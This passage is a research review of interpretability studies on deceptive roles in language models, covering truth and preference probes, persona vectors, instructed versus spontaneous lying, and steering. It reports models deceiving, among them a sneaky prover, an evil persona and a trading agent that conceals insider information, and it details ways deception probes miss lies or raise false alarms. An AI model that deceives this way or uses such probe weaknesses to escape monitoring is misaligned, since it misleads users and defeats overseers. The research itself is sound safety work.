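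The model seems to have kept knowledge of the right answer even when Bob's wrong answers did not depend on it. In a dataset about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never", yet the best probe still recovered 86% of the gap. On addition, Bob's role may have kept the right answer only because the rule for its errors required it, since it is hard to recognise a sum whose first digit is one too high without working out the correct sum. A sneaky prover could also keep knowledge of the right answers, even if it found its wrong answers without first working out the right ones.

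The main results come from a light form of fine-tuning that changes relatively few parameters. Full fine-tuning lowered the best method's recovery from 76% to 69%, averaged over all the models except one that was too expensive to include. The choice of layer also mattered, because probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead of the truth.

Mallen and colleagues also distinguished the two roles using the model's internal activations. They trained probes for the truth at every layer and recorded the typical pattern of scores on Alice's easy questions. A detector that flagged departures from this pattern separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. So the model represents the right answer in both roles but processes it differently.

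### A probe for preferences

To choose which answer to write, a prover must favour some solutions over others as well as know the right answer. The sneaky role reverses part of that ranking. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) investigated whether personas with different preferences represent those preferences in the same way.

The researchers offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one the model carried out. The pool of 6,000 tasks included everyday requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They used these choices to estimate a *utility* for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model picks more reliably over others. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation at the end of the user's message, and took the probe's weight vector as the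 preference vector.

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. When the prompt included "You adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese went up. Across many such prompts, the changes in score closely matched the changes in the model's choices.

A probe could do well by recognising topics the model usually likes, without reading any preference. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a separate text encoder, which represents what a task is about. This second probe predicted the utilities less well, especially for topics left out of its training. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography of the persona, for instance so that it found a subject dull instead of fascinating. In 36 of 40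 comparisons on Gemma, the task that matched the edited sentence had the largest change in score of the 50 tasks.

### Separating shared features from similar tastes

The researchers compared seven personas in Gemma: the default Assistant, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil character called Damien Kross. They measured each persona's utilities separately.

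If the Assistant's probe predicts the mathematician's choices, the two personas may use the same preference features, or they may simply like the same tasks. If both enjoy algebra and avoid fraud, a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences would still appear to transfer. Gilg and colleagues therefore used the correlation between the two personas' utilities as a baseline.

The reason for this choice becomes clear if we suppose that the probe always predicts the Assistant's utilities *u*<sub>A</sub>, with errors unrelated to either persona's tastes. The correlation between its predictions *û* and another persona's utilities *u*<sub>P</sub> would then be

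$$r(\hat u, u_P) = r(\hat u, u_A)\; r(u_A, u_P).$$

The first factor is at most 1, so the probe's correlation with the other persona's utilities cannot be stronger than the correlation between the two personas' utilities. The evil persona is the clearest test because its utilities correlate at −0.146 with the Assistant's. If the probe kept predicting the Assistant's utilities as accurately as before, its correlation with the evil persona's utilities would be 0.867 × −0.146, or about −0.13. The actual correlation was +0.243, so the evil persona's activations must contain information about its own preferences in a form that the Assistant's probe can detect.

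Probes trained on the other personas gave similar results, and the probe beat the baseline in all 42 combinations of a training persona and a different test persona. But the sharing is far from complete. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. Among the six prompted personas, a transferred probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the persona it was tested on, but 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on.

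Some of this bias may come from the probes rather than the model. When the researchers trained a probe on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, its average correlation with the utilities of a persona left out of training rose from 0.49 to 0.71. Different personas' probes had almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.09, but as with truth probes, the low cosine was a poor guide to how well one probe works in place of another.

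The same baseline matters for a prover. Both of its roles get more reward for tidy, convincing solutions, so a preference probe trained on the helpful role might predict many of the sneaky role's choices without detecting any feature that reverses between the roles. Testing the probe on pairs of solutions that the two roles rank in opposite orders is more informative, for the same reason that Mallen and colleagues scored their probes on questions where Alice and Bob disagree.

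### One vector under opposite characters

Gilg and colleagues also tested how the preference vector responds when a persona reverses what counts as good. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless versions on the same topics and gave the model a ready-made reply that fulfilled each request. Under the default Assistant, the probe scored the harmful replies 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. The difference for the text-encoder probe shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not reverse, so the meaning of the text does not seem to explain the result.

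The sign flipped only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activation at the end of the reply. At the end of the request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the evil persona shrank the difference without reversing it.

A similar result for true and false statements is closer to what a sneaky prover does. The researchers had trained the probe on choices between tasks, but in Gemma it also scored true statements about 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones. When the prompt described a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher by almost as much. One would expect this if falsehood had become the preferred output and the model represented it along the usual preference direction. But the text encoder's probe also reversed when a prompt demanded lies, so the wording alone might explain this change.

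Steering provides causal evidence. The researchers added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. As they varied the strength from strongly negative to strongly positive, the probability that the default Assistant in Gemma chose the task with the added vector rose from about 1% to 99%. For the other six personas, it rose from about 5% to 95% on average. A random direction of the same size had no effect on the Assistant's choices.

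A positive push on a task's tokens moved the evil persona's choice toward that task, and the researchers could make the persona choose harmless tasks. If the vector simply made the model obey its persona prompt more, the push should have made the evil persona choose the harmful task no matter which task's tokens received it. The effect also persisted when the researchers moved the persona prompt to an earlier message.

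When the model wrote freely, adding the vector made the evil persona more evil and the contrarian more contrarian, but did not make the default Assistant measurably more evil. This fits the shared-values hypothesis well, because one direction increases whatever the current role favours. The effect of steering a prover with such a vector could therefore depend entirely on which role was active.

### Preferences that training puts in the weights

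Most of this evidence concerns personas created by a prompt, whereas a prover learns its roles through training. Gilg and colleagues got conflicting results for trained characters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model beat the similarity baseline for all 11 fine-tuned characters. One of these characters had learned to hide malice in apparently helpful advice, so it resembles a sneaky prover more than Damien Kross does. Its utilities correlated at −0.14 with the ordinary model's, but at 0.25 with the probe's predictions.

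In Qwen-3.5-122B, the researchers fine-tuned a sadistic character on a mixture of sadistic responses and bad medical and financial advice. The ordinary model's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the ordinary model's. A probe trained on the sadist reached 0.71 on the sadist's own utilities, so a probe could detect its preferences. Training seems to have given this character preferences that the ordinary model's probe did not detect.

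The preference vector also did not control choices in Qwen the way it had in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to compress many personas' preferences into a shared space, while a larger one has room to keep them apart. Two negative results in one model are not enough to settle this, particularly since Qwen's architecture also differs from Gemma's. The researchers do not claim that their vector is unique, because several perpendicular directions predicted preferences on ordinary tasks.

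A prover does not exactly match either case. The sadist comparison was between the same model before and after fine-tuning, while a prover's two roles go through the same training and share the same weights. If the roles stopped sharing preference features, it would be because training had separated them within one model.

### What a role keeps of the Assistant

Preferences are only one part of a persona, and in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared models' activations across whole characters. They had three models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. The direction along which the roles differed most ran from characters such as ghosts and bards to professionals such as reviewers and consultants, with the default Assistant near the professional end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activation minus the average over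 the roles. Steering away from the Assistant made models more likely to adopt other identities, such as a human with a birthplace and a career.

A role's distance from the Assistant on this axis doesn't measure how badly the role behaves. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful responses. A sneaky prover that writes neat, patient explanations could stay close to the Assistant while giving wrong answers.

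In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked which individual features persist when the Assistant plays a role. Using sparse autoencoders at three depths in Gemma-3-4B-IT, they compared the default Assistant with four roleplay personas and with characters in stories the model wrote. They then steered with each candidate feature to see what it did. Some brought out the Assistant's habits or its identity as an AI.

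Many of these features stayed active in the roleplay personas. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona. A feature for being an artificial system was active in 47 to 98.9% of samples, depending on the persona. In stories, almost all the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were active in no more than 2.2% of samples. Danilov and colleagues conclude that roleplay personas are built on top of the Assistant and that story characters are not. They found the same overall pattern in Llama-3.1-8B.

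Roleplay personas and story characters shared features for immersive writing. One of these features was active in 4.3% of Assistant samples, all story samples, and nearly all samples for three of the four personas. Subtracting it made the output read like an assistant trying to portray a character. This suggests that the model can play a role by adding a mode of writing to the Assistant without replacing it.

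The four personas were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. None was deceptive, and most of the conversations were about emotions. Almost any friendly speaker would validate the user's feelings in such conversations, while a story character usually has no user to respond to. The contrast between roleplay and stories may therefore partly reflect whether the speaker is answering someone. The 36 roles in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) are better suited to a study of deceptive roles. They include the deceptive characters that Mahadik and Skapars used as coordinates for probes, along with sincerely ignorant roles such as an "honest novice".

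The study's method also kept it from testing whether roles share the Assistant's knowledge. Danilov and colleagues wanted features that distinguish the three settings, so they discarded any that were about equally active in all of them. This filter would have removed a feature for the right answer if it worked the same way in every role. The results still support the claim that roles share the Assistant's character.

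### Facts that reverse with the role

The strongest evidence against a fixed record of the truth comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers, and read the activations at the answer. In an empty conversation, they trained a linear classifier to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. For each set of questions, they then calculated a margin,

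$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big],$$

where φ is the classifier's score, *a*⁺ is the factual answer to question *q* and *a*⁻ is the non-factual one. A positive margin means that factual answers generally score higher. If the margin is negative, the classifier has them the wrong way round.

In the first test, Lampinen and colleagues gave the model a prompt with the statement that today is opposite day, followed by two examples of false answers. The model's accuracy on general questions dropped from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative. A direction for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. They thought that these directions might represent whichever answer the model treats as correct behaviour. In an empty conversation, that would normally be the factual answer.

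The researchers therefore retrained the classifier on questions from both empty and opposite-day conversations, labelling each answer by whether it was factually true. This forced the classifier to find a direction that did not depend on whether the prompt had inverted the answers. They then replayed two long conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and another in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

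The model's representation of general facts mostly stayed the same. For example, it still represented as factual that sound cannot travel through the vacuum of space, and its accuracy on general questions was 95% after both conversations. Its representation of facts about the subject under discussion reversed. Before the conversation about consciousness, the model represented "no" as the factual answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), and afterwards it represented "yes" as the factual answer. Its answers also changed, with accuracy on the questions about chakras dropping from 77.8% to 0%.

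These changes could happen quickly. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representation switched back and forth as the model took each side. After the chakra conversation, a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers moved the representation partway back. But a story about a civilisation inside the sun had hardly any effect, and one about a conscious language model had much less effect than the conversations did. The representation seems to have depended on the model's role and not just on the ideas in the text.

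The switching partly supports the shared-knowledge hypothesis. If taking one side had erased the other answer, the model could not have restored it in the next message. Lampinen and colleagues also interpret the changes as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows. But the results count against a simple version of the hypothesis in which one "truth" direction has the same meaning in every role. A probe trained on a prover's helpful role could mark 36 as true in the sneaky role.

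The results from the quirky models have not been reconciled with those of Lampinen and colleagues. Mallen and colleagues found that probes transferred better from Alice to Bob in more capable models, but Lampinen and colleagues found stronger reversals in larger models and little change in one with 4 billion parameters. Mallen and colleagues trained the two roles into the weights, while Lampinen and colleagues induced them with a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and because they read the activations after the answer, they could not easily check whether those activations affected it.

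The reversals also make it harder to say what a lie is. Von Klinski and colleagues define lying by what the default assistant believes, so a statement can be a lie even when it agrees with the character being played. Applying this definition inside a model requires a probe that can detect what the assistant believes while another role is speaking.

### How a probe can reverse while the truth remains

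*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a truth probe can fail completely even though the truth is still in the activations. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Who asks | True bit | Answer the role requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
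| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the last two columns are identical, so a probe trained only on allies could be detecting either the true bit or the required answer. With rivals, the columns are opposites. If the probe were detecting the required answer, it would get every rival case backwards, and its AUROC for the truth would be 0. Its AUROCs for the truth and for the required answer always add up to 1 in the rival cases. Mallen and colleagues had noticed the same ambiguity in their probes for Alice.

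Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on the game, which makes the trained model more like a prover than a model that follows a prompt. It lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe trained on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival cases, while a probe trained on both ally and rival cases scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe must have used something in the activations that carried the truth, other than the required answer and the listener's identity, because no weighted sum of those two values gives the true bit in all four combinations.

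This may explain the reversals on opposite day, where the required answers also differ from the facts. It does not fully explain the later conversations, because Lampinen and colleagues had already trained on opposite day and the topic-specific facts still reversed. A direction that separates truth from the required answer in one kind of role may not do so in another.

The game is also much easier than writing a proof. Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the probe trained on both listeners was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that it was reading a result the model had computed. But this model deceived rivals only some of the time, and three attempts to teach the harder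 game with rewards failed. There is still no example of a model that reliably deceives after reward training while a probe reads a truth the model had to work out.

It is also unclear whether the deceptive role uses the truth that the probe reads. Adding the second probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma model produced at most two truthful answers to rivals in 1,000 attempts. A much stronger push in Qwen2.5-14B made 57% of the answers truthful in rival cases where the true bit was 1, but the push was the same in every case, so it may just have made the answer "1" more likely. The evidence that roles share knowledge is therefore better than the evidence about how they use it. For preferences, steering has at least shown that one vector can control the choices of several roles.

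### How training can change what a role treats as true

Even if a role begins with the Assistant's knowledge, enough training might change that knowledge. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested historical personas such as Darwin, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, and found that the effect depends heavily on the training method. The researchers put truth-probe scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones, then measured how far each method moved a character's false beliefs towards 1.

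Fine-tuning on 300 examples of a character's answers moved them by only 0.05. A more intensive method, which also trained the model to describe itself as the character, moved them by 0.12. The largest shift, 0.28, occurred in a model with emergent misalignment, for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible. The researchers also presented false claims as the models' own statements, then challenged them by saying that many experts disagreed. The lightly trained characters stood by their claims 14% of the time, compared with 62% for the intensively trained ones and 56% for the misaligned model.

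These results are hard to reconcile with the complete reversals in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations. The difference does not seem to come from reading the statements in the user's message instead of the model's own reply, because the researchers got similar results both ways. However, they trained their probe on plain true and false statements rather than answers to questions, which may have made it less sensitive to what the model was about to defend.

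A prover is trained long and intensively, so its sneaky role could change more than a lightly trained Darwin. But Darwin's training data presents his beliefs as correct, while the sneaky prover is told to include a flaw in its solution, and its reward depends on the answer being wrong. A prover that came to represent 36 as the father's true age might also give that answer in its helpful role and lose reward.

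## Whether a direction tracks deception or the instruction, and whether it causes lying

The sneaky prover's instruction to include a flaw stays in its context while it writes every step. A probe that separates the model's helpful and sneaky roles might therefore be detecting deception or just the instruction. If the model has a shared deception representation, the same direction should also appear when it deceives without being instructed to, and pushing activations along that direction should make it lie. The other two hypotheses don't predict either result.

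### Lying under orders and lying under temptation

Luikham compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In both datasets, the system prompt (background text that comes before the user's question) describes a scenario and includes a fact that the user then asks about. In one instructed scenario, an autonomous delivery vehicle needed remote help to finish its route, and the user asks whether it completed the delivery on its own. The system prompt also instructs the model to answer honestly, deceive by fabrication or deceive by omission. In the spontaneous dataset, the system prompt gives the model an incentive to deceive instead of an instruction. In one scenario, a factory's incident report states that a guard failure injured a worker, and the prompt includes a warning that reporting this will bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. The user asks whether a guard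 failure caused an injury.

The instructed dataset labels each answer by the instruction the model was given. For the spontaneous dataset, another model (GPT-4.1 mini) labeled each answer by what it said, and Luikham kept the answers with one clear type of deception, along with matching honest ones. In a check of 120 answers, its labels matched a human rater's 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission.

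The cosines given earlier, 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, were measured on the answer tokens at layer 35 of 80. At the last token of the prompt, they were 0.052 and 0.008, compared with 0.011 by chance. So the two kinds of deception look almost unrelated until the model starts answering. A decision to deceive may form only during the answer. Or the directions may share a feature of deceptive answers, such as contradicting a fact in the prompt, rather than a decision to deceive.

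### What a cosine of 0.5 means

A cosine of 0.519 is an angle of about 59 degrees, and 0.435 is about 64 degrees. To see what that implies, suppose that each direction has length 1 and combines a shared part *s* with a private part of its own, all perpendicular to one another:

$$u = \sqrt{c}\,s + \sqrt{1-c}\,p_1, \qquad v = \sqrt{c}\,s + \sqrt{1-c}\,p_2$$

The private parts add nothing to the dot product of *u* and *v*, so the cosine is *c*. Under this decomposition, the shared part makes up 52% of each fabrication direction's squared length. Only 27% of one direction's squared length lies along the other, because the other also contains a private part. Supporters of a shared representation can therefore cite the 52% figure, and supporters of separate representations the 27% figure.

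The direction *s* could be anything that separates deceptive from honest answers in both datasets, and the calculation doesn't show that it is deception. But the true directions may be closer than measured, because averages over a limited number of answers contain noise, which tends to lower the cosine. The cosines also rose when Luikham removed the direction that separates the two datasets from each other, so some of the angle reflects the difference between the settings rather than between the deceptions.

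### Probes that transfer better one way

The probes give clearer evidence because one set was trained on data that contained no instruction. The table shows the results at layer 35.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed answers | Instructed answers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous answers | Instructed answers | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous answers | Spontaneous answers | 0.934 | 0.981 |
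| Last token of instructed prompts | Spontaneous answers | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| Last token of spontaneous prompts | Last token of spontaneous prompts | 0.530 | 0.604 |

We learn very little from the perfect score in the first row, since a probe that detected only the instruction would get it too. The second row is more useful because a probe trained on spontaneous answers cannot have learned to detect an instruction to deceive, so it must be detecting some other signal in instructed lies. That signal could still be a conflict between the answer and the prompt, because every scenario states the truth. The original sneaky prover receives a problem without its answer, so a probe could not use this cue there.

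Transfer from instructed to spontaneous cases was worse. The 0.918 comes from the best combination of token positions, and at layers 20 and 25 the same kind of probe performed at chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects the more obvious traces of instructed deception. Another possible explanation is that the judge's noisier labels made probes trained on spontaneous cases less likely to rely on details of one setting.

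Instructed probes were particularly bad at identifying the type of deception. When one classified spontaneous answers as honest, omission or fabrication, it was right about 99.5% of the honest answers but only 39.3% of the omissions and even fewer of the fabrications. Guessing would get a third of each right. The equivalent spontaneous probe, tested on instructed answers, correctly classified 94% of the honest answers, 92% of the omissions and every fabrication. Luikham gives only the accuracy for each type, so the instructed probe may have confused fabrication with omission or labelled deceptive answers honest. The second error seems likely to account for much of the failure, since the probe almost never mislabelled an honest answer.

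*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a much larger gap. Its detectors for two Llama models separated instructed deception from truthful answers with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but their AUROCs on spontaneous deception were only 0.53 to 0.72. Only 122 of the 70B model's 2,928 deceptive test responses were spontaneous, so an overall score would have almost completely hidden the poor performance on them.

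The near-chance result at the last prompt token may not hold for longer tasks. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) found that an AI agent's activations before a decision predicted whether it would later deceive. An agent has usually done some work by that point, whereas Llama had only read a short scenario. The study's labels describe what the agents did, so the activations predict deceptive behaviour but are not direct evidence of an intention to deceive.

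### Fiction, role-play and obedience

A probe that has learned to detect instructions to deceive should also respond to harmless text that resembles them. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this on two of Apollo's probes, one trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-play. They wrote prompts that sound deceptive but lead to answers that mislead nobody. They had the model answer sarcastically, give "wrong answers only", speak as an alien or a medieval peasant, or recite or translate a deceptive line. The probes often flagged the answers as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues' generic probe also flagged many innocent pieces of fiction. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* lists another failure, in which a probe fires when a model honestly confesses to an earlier deception.

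Averaging a probe's scores over a whole response may hide a deception confined to a small part of it, a risk for which Gupta and colleagues cite Parrack and colleagues (2025). This could happen with a long sneaky proof that has one bad step.

It is unclear whether a probe should fire on role-play. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that an actor says false things without trying to fool the audience. In one scenario from a popular honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that they were, but included descriptions of its posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

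A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think this is better described as a change of belief than as a lie. The sneaky prover's prompt describes the flaw as a study aid, so the model may be role-playing rather than deceiving. A probe that detected no deception in the resulting solution might therefore be correct.

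Luikham's spontaneous prompts have this ambiguity too. They give the model a job and describe the negative consequences of honesty, which a model could take as a hint about how it is expected to act.

Probes have more trouble separating honesty from obedience than from fiction. Von Klinski and colleagues ran a test in which the wrong sum followed a formatting instruction and the right sum broke it, and every earlier probe but one had an AUROC below 0.4. One of the probes that failed had been trained on honest and deceptive answers to the same prompts, so it could not have learned to recognise a deceptive prompt. It scored 0.901 when true and false answers both followed a character's prompt, but 0.032 on the formatting test. Matching the prompts had removed one shortcut, but the probe could still rely on whether an answer followed the instruction. This is a further reason to expect false alarms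 on a sneaky prover's correct steps. The opposite-day experiment, in which a direction for facts reversed along with the answers the prompt required, looks like a related effect.

The wording of an answer can also mislead a probe. *The Geometry of Lies* covers cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, and some of these denials are lies while others are honest. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge identifies the lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without using the activations. The researchers then looked only at replies consisting of the exact sentence "I do not know the answer." On Llama, their main directions, built from deceptive and honest characters, did no better on these replies than random directions. A direction built to separate questions the model can answer from unanswerable ones did better. It distinguished lies from identically worded honest denials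 clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. That result fits the shared-knowledge hypothesis, since the useful signal was what the model knew.

A model isn't necessarily honest when a probe detects no deception, either. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes can miss a model that treats its harmful conduct as justified.

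### Steering one kind of deception with the other

The results so far concern only detection. To test whether the directions cause deception, Luikham added them to or subtracted them from every token at layers 19 to 32 while the model answered. The directions that worked best came from the last prompt token. The table gives the average deception rating on a scale of 0 to 100, along with the range for six random directions of the same length.

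| Prompt and type of deception | No steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subtracting the direction** | | | | |
| Incentive, fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 4.1–10.5 |
| Incentive, omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 44.7–59.9 |
| Instruction to fabricate | 91.0 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 82.7–92.3 |
| Instruction to omit | 79.9 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 79.3–81.0 |
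| **Adding the direction** | | | | |
| Incentive, fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 | 3.9–7.3 |
| Incentive, omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 | 37.1–51.7 |
| Instruction to be honest, fabrication | 0.4 | 78.3 | 22.4 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Instruction to be honest, omission | 2.3 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 3.6–5.3 |

Both directions work outside the setting they came from, and random directions mostly have no effect. The instructed direction is usually stronger, the reverse of the probe result. However, the spontaneous direction did slightly better on spontaneous omissions.

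The experiment shows that the instructed direction can control spontaneous deception, but not that spontaneous deception normally depends on it or that the two kinds of deception have a common cause. The direction is the average activation at the last prompt token after an instruction to deceive, minus the average after an instruction to be honest. Adding it may therefore work much like telling the model to deceive, and subtracting it like telling the model to be honest. An instruction to be honest could stop a spontaneous lie whatever had caused it.

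This objection doesn't apply to the spontaneous direction, which was computed without an instruction. But that direction is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single deception direction. At the last prompt token, it is almost perpendicular to the instructed direction, yet both steer the model. (Luikham reports the cosine similarities for layer 35, slightly above the steered layers.) It seems that more than one direction can push a model into lying.

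Spontaneous fabrication was rare before steering, so the share of fabrications that steering turned honest is based on few cases. The shares were 96.55% for the instructed direction and 86.2% for the spontaneous one, which match 28 and 25 cases out of 29. If there were 29 cases, the 95% intervals are about 83% to 99% and 69% to 95%, respectively.

The 35% for random directions seems high for a control, probably largely because of how the cases were chosen. All of them began as fabrications, so steering could only reduce the number of fabrications among them, and the figure leaves out honest answers that became fabrications. The average rating over all the prompts includes both kinds of change, and it stayed close to its starting value under random steering.

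A more serious weakness is that the random directions disturbed the model less. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 4.81 without steering. Subtracting a random direction raised it to at most 5.21, while subtracting the instructed fabrication direction raised it to 7.28. A better control would be a meaningful direction that is unrelated to honesty but does as much damage. Still, general damage can't easily explain why adding a direction produces deception and subtracting it removes deception, while the judge rated most of the answers coherent. A larger limitation is that all of these results come from one model.

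### Detecting without controlling

A direction that detects something well may also be poor at controlling it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied hallucination, rather than deception, in Gemma 2-2B-it. They asked the model about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the real from the invented with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Adding the difference-of-means direction for invented places, which also detected them perfectly, led the model to make up more answers.

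The last step of a language model shows how this can happen. The model gives each possible next token *t* a score, which is roughly the product of the final activation *h* with an output vector *w<sub>t</sub>* for that token. Adding a direction *d* with strength α changes the gap between a refusing token and a complying one by

$$\alpha\,(w_{\text{refuse}} - w_{\text{comply}}) \cdot d.$$

If *d* is perpendicular to the difference between the output vectors, this change is zero, however well *d* separates real places from invented ones. The formula covers only the direct effect of steering, but steering in earlier layers can also affect the output indirectly, through later computation.

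Galeone and colleagues built a direction for detection by subtracting the output vectors of confident openings such as "The" from those of cautious ones such as "Unfortunately". To control the model, they built a second direction by subtracting the vectors of complying openings from those of refusing ones. The cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. They take this consistently low value as a sign of the gap between detecting a behavior and controlling it.

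The word lists may better explain the cosine of 0.12. Both directions favour "I" and count against "The", but they have opposite effects on "It". If the output vectors of different tokens were perpendicular and equally long, these three shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11. If anything, this suggests that the directions for detection and control have even less in common than 0.12 implies.

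The size of the gap in practice is less clear. After rotating the detector 15 degrees towards the control direction, Galeone and colleagues got the model to refuse 60% of questions about plausible invented facts, up from 13%, with one false alarm among 55 real questions. But in an earlier trial with 20 invented places, the unrotated detector raised refusals from 60% to 85% and the rotated one raised them to 90%, a difference of one place, which is too small to show that the rotation helped.

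For comparison, Galeone and colleagues studied a different behaviour, Gemma's default habit of wrapping data in code formatting. One direction taken from the output vectors both detected this habit and removed it every time. A second detector, built from activations, was nearly perpendicular to that direction. A detector and a steering direction can therefore have a low cosine even when the behaviour is easy to steer, and Galeone and colleagues conclude that the cosine cannot predict whether steering will work. For a prover, a probe direction perpendicular to the best steering direction would not prove that the two concern different things.

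Nyoma's failed attempts to steer a Qwen model into lying seem to show the same kind of gap for deception. Steering removed the correct word every time, which at first looked like success, but the replacements were nonsense, such as "Snowfall" for Everest. At moderate steering strength, the model's answers expressed uncertainty.

Luikham found the opposite pattern in a much larger model, with steering working best at a position where probes hardly detect spontaneous deception. Gupta and colleagues sensibly conclude from earlier work on this mismatch that a feature can still be useful for detection when steering with it fails, but that the failure weakens the claim that the feature causes the behaviour. A probe that works on a sneaky prover could therefore be useful for monitoring even if the feature it reads does not cause the deception.

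### Deceptive output without a deceptive mechanism

Even successful steering does not establish that the model was deceiving. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it makes the trade and denies it. The transcript looks deceptive, but the system did not select the denial for its effect on the listener.

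Language models have something like the second coin, because they usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability. Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B a factual record, asked a yes-or-no question about it, and recorded which answer the model scored higher before any sampling. False answers appeared even when the model scored the true one higher. Where the sampling settings left the false answer possible, about one sample in five was false. A sneaky prover could likewise write 36 even though it scored 45 higher. Researchers who save only the finished solution couldn't tell whether the error came from sampling.

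Asking a model afterwards doesn't show whether it knew the right answer when it replied. When Shkolnikov told the models to choose a secret option and reply only "DONE", their later answers about which option they had chosen were spread across all ten. When the prompt named the secret option, they put about 99.9% of the probability on it. A prover that later reports having known the right answer may likewise have worked it out only when asked.

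One of Shkolnikov's experiments did find signs of actual deception. The model plays a trading system that has acted on a secret tip, and a manager asks whether it had non-public information. In one version, the manager already knows about the tip, so a denial cannot fool her. The preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when she did not know and a denial could fool her. With negatively framed questions, however, the difference shrank to 8 points in Gemma and 1 in Qwen.

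Another experiment tested where the strategy comes from. Some prompts gave Alpha a goal and a reason to hide the tip, and others also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. That instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The gap remained large when the models could reason first. At least in these two models, a motive was much less effective than an explicit instruction.

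A sneaky prover's prompt tells it to deceive, and its reward gives it something like a motive. But thousands of rewards could also make deception a habit. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines to be let out to play. Its owner believes it needs the toilet, but the dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Varying what Amy knows would test the prover in the same way, but nobody has yet reported the result for a prover whose verifier already has the answer.

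## Whether training the deceptive role changes the helpful one

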